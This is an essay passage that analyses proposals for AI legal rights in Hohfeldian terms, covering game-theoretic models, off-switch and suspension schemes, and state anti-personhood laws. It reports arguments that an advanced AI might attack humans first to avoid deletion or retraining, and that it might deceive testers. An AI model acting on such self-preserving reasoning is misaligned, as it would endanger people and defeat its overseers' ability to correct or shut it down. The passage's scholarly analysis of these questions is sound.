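The Code's wording on cyclists supports Gunkel less than it first seems to. The Code gives "a person riding a bicycle" on a sidewalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, and the next sentence gives the same to "a personal delivery device". The drafters might have deliberately named the person in one sentence and the machine in the other, or they might have named the machine because nobody rides a delivery robot. As Basbøll points out, the Code also gives an electric bicycle "or an operator" of one the rights of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle", and nobody concludes that bicycles hold rights.

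The Code of Virginia gives a further reason to prefer Basbøll's reading, which he does not mention. It also provides that a device "shall" include an identifying number and have brakes. A robot cannot fit its own brakes, so this duty must fall on the people who build or run it. If "device" is shorthand for those people in this clause, it can be shorthand for them in the pedestrian clause too.

The will and interest theories also support him. A driver's duty to stop for the robot protects the operator's property and business, and the operator is the one who can sue or settle. The driver can owe the operator this duty without knowing who the operator is, just as Sreenivasan's hiker owed a duty to Blackacre's unknown owner. This answers a possible objection from Gunkel, that the driver meets only the robot and may not know who runs it.

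Basbøll thinks the disagreement is ultimately about how courts would rule, and he expects a judge to dismiss any lawsuit brought on a robot's behalf. Even if Gunkel won such a lawsuit, the robot would still be property, and under Kurki's theory it would not be a legal person.

### Whether personhood can be unbundled

Virginia wrote a small set of rules for one kind of machine in one setting. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, want societies to design AI personhood in a similar way. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons, and they think communities can confer each one separately. For example, an AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. They model this on Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which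 showed that someone may have a right to use land but no right to sell it.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI program that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it causes harm. A court looking for a responsible person might find nobody. They compare this to maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when its owners are out of reach. They suggest giving such an AI a form of legal personhood, so that a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

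Leibo and colleagues use the Whanganui River to illustrate the protective side of personhood. New Zealand recognised the river as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua in 2017, and local Māori regard it as an ancestor. Leibo and colleagues imagine a community that comes to see a long-lived AI in a similar way, after the AI has taught their children and preserved their history for generations.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, expect hybrid statuses to fail. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. They also distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, whom the law recognises rather than creates and whose basic rights rest on facts about what they are. Alexander and colleagues regard these categories as mutually exclusive, and they worry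 that blurring them would make the law contradictory and hard to predict. They accept that courts may be able to manage today's copyright and damages cases while treating AI systems as objects. But they ask what will happen when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, and when countries disagree about whether to allow this.

They also reject the precedents of ships, cargo and rivers. An action against a ship or a cargo lets a court decide who gets the property when the owner is absent or unknown, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but it does not make the casks responsible for anything. In the case of rivers, the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself, because a legislature can create or abolish a legal person but not a river.

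Alexander and colleagues are right about ships. In Hohfeld's terms, the court has a power to sell the ship and its owners have a liability, while the ship has no duty. The same method might deal with much of the problem of ownerless AI, because a court could seize the AI's funds without deciding that the AI was a person. Personhood would matter more if people wanted the AI to respond to its own duties or make contracts in its own name.

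Tailored bundles may still be coherent, since existing law already gives infants claims without most duties and companies powers without family rights. Leibo and colleagues describe the bundle as the obligations an entity owes to others and the obligations others owe to it. This description covers duties and claims but omits powers and immunities, although their contracting AI would need a power to make contracts.

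The difference between the two kinds of person matters most for immunities. A legislature can change or abolish the rights it gives a company, but people usually think it should not be able to do this to a human being's basic rights. The lack of such protection may be harmless for a trading program that exists to make money. An AI that could suffer would be in a much weaker position if the legislature could cancel its claim against cruelty whenever the claim became inconvenient. A tailored status could include an immunity against repeal for the AI that could suffer and omit it for the trading program.

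## What AI rights proposals and developers' duties would change

Rights for AI systems could consist mostly of powers, as in a 2026 proposal to let them trade as companies do, or mostly of claims and immunities, as in another proposal from that year to protect some of them from deletion. Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood, and AI developers already have obligations of their own. This section classifies these proposals and laws by Hohfeld's positions, although the people behind them do not.

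### Contract, property and tort

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and bring tort suits. They mean systems with roughly human ability and goals that conflict with people's. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has the privilege of deleting or retraining it, and has good reason to do so, because a system that pursues its own goals wastes expensive computing power. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack people first.

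Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as players in a game. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would not change its choice, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

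An obvious remedy is to give the AI a claim not to be harmed. In the main example of the published article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, such a right prevents war, but the peace depends on humans exploiting the AI. Legal penalties stop humans from treating an obedient AI as badly as they otherwise would, so when humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The abstract of an earlier version dismissed the remedy on the ground that a right not to be needlessly harmed would "have little effect".

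The peace is also fragile. Suppose the right transfers an amount *t* from the humans to an obedient AI. Then:

- The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000, which is what it would get by fighting.
- Humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 2,000.

Any amount *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 works. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* would have to be both more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. No right of this kind can then keep the peace, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

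Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect the right. Respecting it would require them to give something up, so they would be tempted to repeal it, and the AI would expect them to. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI would have a claim but no immunity against losing it.

A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be no better, because there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a side that breaks a contract has to pay damages, which makes cheating unprofitable. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Humans could still repeal the AI's rights, but the profits from trade give them a reason not to, which makes up for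 the AI's lack of an immunity.

This result is weaker than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, but a side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade therefore adds a peaceful equilibrium without removing the violent one, and each side still has to trust the other to choose peace.

The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Partners who trade every day meet this condition unless they discount gains a year away by more than about a fifth. Partners who trade once a year would have to be almost indifferent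 to delay. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument works only if exchanges are frequent or valuable.

The three rights break down as follows.

| Right | What the AI would gain | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Powers to make contracts and sue over them, claims to performance, and duties to perform | The people it trades with |
| Property | Privileges of using its money and computing power, claims that others not take them, powers to transfer them, and an immunity against others transferring them | Everyone, including its developer |
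| Tort | Claims that others not damage or destroy it, and a power to sue if they do | Everyone, including its developer |

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the developer would lose the privilege of taking whatever the AI earns and the power to stop the AI from making bargains. The developer would also lose the privilege of destroying the AI at will, because Salib and Goldstein think an offer from someone entitled to destroy you is closer to a threat. Their proposal therefore includes much the same claim against harm that they consider too weak by itself.

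They call the package "positive" rights and contrast it with the negative rights that advocates of AI welfare usually want. This contrast is not quite right, since a claim that others not take one's property is also negative. The package differs mainly in its powers, which let the AI create new claims by trading and enforce them in court. It also gives the AI something to lose, so fines could deter it, as they could deter Kurki's share-trading AI.

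### A right to continue existing

Some well-known figures in AI safety oppose AI rights because they want to be able to turn dangerous systems off and worry that rights would make a mandatory off-switch harder to justify. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio has called demands for AI rights a huge mistake.

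Alexander and Simon reply that the law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require an off-switch. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not advocate building systems that would. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds one. They assume that such an AI would have a fundamental right to continue existing, much like a human's right to life.

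Alexander and Simon first set aside AI systems with the status of companies. A state has the power to dissolve a company, so the company has a liability to lose its legal existence, whereas a natural person has an immunity. Since the power to dissolve a company is already an off-switch, they conclude that the off-switch is a problem only for AI systems with the status of natural persons.

Dissolving a company ends its legal relations, but any software it runs on may keep running. Once the company's claims are gone, officials may have the privilege of shutting the software down, but they still need the physical ability to do so, which Hohfeld distinguishes from a legal power. Deleting an AI is also a physical act, so an immunity alone would not forbid it. A right to continue existing must also include a claim that others not delete the AI, which the immunity then protects from repeal.

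The rest of Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between suspending an AI and deleting it. If engineers pause an AI and save its current state and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they can restart it later. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep, except that a sleeping person still ages. Suspension would restrict the AI's liberty, but the law already restricts human liberty through quarantine and pre-trial detention.

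Under their scheme, a trusted monitoring system that is not a person would suspend an AI as soon as it detected certain signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and an agent the AI had chosen in advance would speak for it. The government might have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals. Without these repeated reviews, a suspension could become permanent, which Alexander and Simon regard as equivalent to deletion. If an AI had already done serious harm, a criminal trial could end in its deletion, but only under the standards that govern the death penalty.

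The hearing comes after the suspension, which answers the objection that rights would leave people waiting for a court while a dangerous AI kept running. But Alexander and Simon would recognise only AI systems that reliably act on moral principles, and would treat the others as objects that people may switch off, so somebody would have to decide which kind a system was, perhaps after it had deceived its testers. Alexander and Simon also accept that keeping dangerous systems in storage leaves some risk, because the systems might later be restarted.

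Alexander and Simon expect a credible guarantee against deletion to make AI systems less inclined to resist suspension. But Salib and Goldstein think basic negative rights, including a right against deletion, are hard to make credible. Giving an AI the immunity of a natural person would partly address this problem because a legislature could not lawfully revoke the AI's claim against deletion, but it would not reassure an AI that expected people to break the law.

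### Whether courts can balance the two rights

Alexander and Simon want courts to balance the AI's rights against the human right to safety. If the conflict is between the AI's claim against suspension and the state's privilege to suspend it, only one of them exists, and a court that "balances" them is deciding how far the claim extends, as in the *Mogul* case.

But two claims can conflict. The state may owe people a duty to suspend a dangerous AI and owe the AI a duty not to suspend it. In the notation used earlier:

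- D(state, people, suspend)
- D(state, AI, not-suspend)

Both can be true, because the state owes the duties to different parties. But it cannot fulfil both duties, just as a person who promises the same car to two buyers will wrong one of them. Hohfeld's table shows that such a conflict is possible but gives no rule for resolving it, so a court that weighs the two duties is not making the mistake Hohfeld criticised.

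A court could therefore describe a justified suspension in two ways. It could hold that the AI's claim never covered suspensions that follow a fair procedure, so the state breached no duty, or that the state breached its duty to the AI for a good enough reason. Alexander and Simon mention this choice in a footnote and call it mainly verbal, but it could affect compensation. An AI that spent ten years in storage because of a mistaken alarm would have an obvious basis for compensation if the state had breached a duty to it. Otherwise, the AI would need a separate rule entitling it to compensation, which a legislature could provide.

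### Laws against AI personhood

Some legislators want to rule out such questions altogether. Idaho passed the first law of this kind in 2022. It lists AI, along with inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and parts of the environment, among the things that "shall not be granted personhood" in Idaho. The first draft said "animals", which arguably included human beings, and had no exception for companies. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, soon introduced a replacement that fixed both problems. Liebman (2026) reproduces the law's text and traces its history in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*.

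The law does not mention any particular claim or power, so its effect depends on what personhood means. On the version of the Orthodox View on which anything with a legal right is a person, Idaho has ruled out both claims and powers for AI systems. On Kurki's view, a few claims do not make something a person, so Idaho could still give robots claims against cruelty.

The law appears in the Idaho Code's chapter on "Parties to Actions", in the part on civil proceedings, which suggests that it mainly concerns powers. It probably at least prevents an AI from suing in its own name. That would defeat Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends on AI systems being able to enforce their contracts. It would not stop Idaho from making cruelty to robots a crime, because the state could enforce that duty itself.

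Companies could also provide a way around the ban. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the Idaho law conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI systems operate. Such a company would hold the powers and claims, but the AI would in practice decide how to use them.

Under Utah's 2024 law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood ..." an AI. "May not" could mean that officials have a duty not to do this, or that they have a disability, meaning they lack the power to do it and any attempt would have no legal effect. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because the ban would achieve little if grants made in violation of it still took effect.

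Even on that reading, a later legislature could repeal the law. Liebman describes the Idaho and Utah laws as binding lawmakers as well as courts and agencies, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes further, treating every law of this type as closing the question permanently. These laws may be politically hard to reverse, but an ordinary statute does not normally take away a future legislature's legal power to change it.

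Four states had enacted such laws by mid-2026, according to the forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, but not all of the laws do the same thing.

| State | Year | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bans granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for interpreting the state's code |
| Utah | 2024 | Bars governmental entities from granting or recognising AI personhood |
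| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

Of the laws passed before Tennessee's, Liebman counts only Idaho's and Utah's as true bans. North Dakota's original bill would have banned granting personhood "or any right personhood entails", but legislators replaced the ban with a definition. Tennessee's law, as summarised by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, is also a definition. It keeps AI systems from acquiring rights that the code gives to a "person", but the legislature could still give AI systems rights by naming them, as Virginia's legislature did with delivery robots.

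A Wisconsin bill would have gone much further by barring AI systems from marrying or having any other legal rights or responsibilities, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). That wording would cover claims, powers and duties under any theory of personhood. Missouri's *HB 1769* would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and specifically bar them from being spouses or domestic partners.

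Legislators in twelve states had introduced bills on AI personhood or consciousness by September 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. In September, the Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill that would ensure AI isn't considered a person and prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal responsibility (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

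Concern about responsibility is one of the main reasons for these bills, but denying personhood to an AI does not make anyone else responsible for what it does. The developer has a duty to a person the AI injures only if tort law or some other rule gives that person a claim against the developer.

### What developers owe, and to whom

Developers' obligations can be sorted by who, if anyone, has the matching claim. Under Article 18 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market. The authorities may have a claim to see the documents. A person whom the system harms probably has no such claim, so unless the state counts as the claimant, this obligation resembles the duties owed to nobody in particular.

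Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. If a bank uses a high-risk system to assess a loan application and refuses the loan, an applicant who thinks the decision harms their fundamental rights can obtain a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If the bank has to explain only when the applicant asks, the applicant first has a power to create the bank's duty by asking, and then has a claim to the explanation. The Hungarian citizens who can ask for a local representative's asset declaration have the same kind of power.

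That claim is against the bank (the "deployer" in the Act), not the developer. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. If the developer fails to do this, the bank may be unable to give a proper explanation, but it does not follow from Article 86 that the applicant has a claim against the developer.

Other obligations concern how an AI system is treated, and a duty about an AI is easy to confuse with a duty owed to it. The last two examples in the table below are hypothetical.

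| Kind of duty | Example | Who has the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to a user or other affected person | A bank's duty to explain a decision that relied on AI | The loan applicant |
| Owed to nobody in particular | A developer's duty to keep technical documentation | Nobody, or the state |
| About an AI | A developer's contract with an archive to preserve a model | The archive |
| Owed to an AI | A duty not to delete an AI that the law recognises as a person | The AI |

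According to Alexander and Simon, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a public commitment in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment is hard to place in this table. One of Anthropic's reasons for it is the possible welfare of the models. Alexander and Simon cite it as evidence that long-term storage is affordable.

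Anthropic's commitment is about AI systems, but it probably creates no legal duty to them. A model is not a legal person that can accept a promise, and no statute gives it a claim to have its weights preserved. As against the model, Anthropic therefore still has the privilege of deleting it, and could withdraw the commitment without breaching any duty to it. Someone who had relied on the commitment might have a claim under contract law, and a regulator might object if the company had misled the public, but those claims would belong to the person or the regulator, not to the model.

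The moral answer may be different. People who make a promise ordinarily cannot release themselves from it, because that power belongs to the person they promised. If Anthropic's statement was a promise to its models, and if models can hold moral claims, the company cannot cancel it at will. On the interest theory, a model's claim depends on whether preservation is good for the model in a way that matters for its own sake. On the will theory, it depends on whether the model can control the duty, for example by agreeing to deletion. If the statement only announced company policy, Anthropic could change it like any other policy.

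Anthropic could give up some of this freedom by signing a binding contract with an independent archive. It would then owe the archive a duty to preserve the weights, which it could not end alone. But the archive could still agree to release Anthropic from that duty, and the model would have no say. To prevent that, a legislature would have to give the model its own claim, and give the power to waive it either to the model or to no one.
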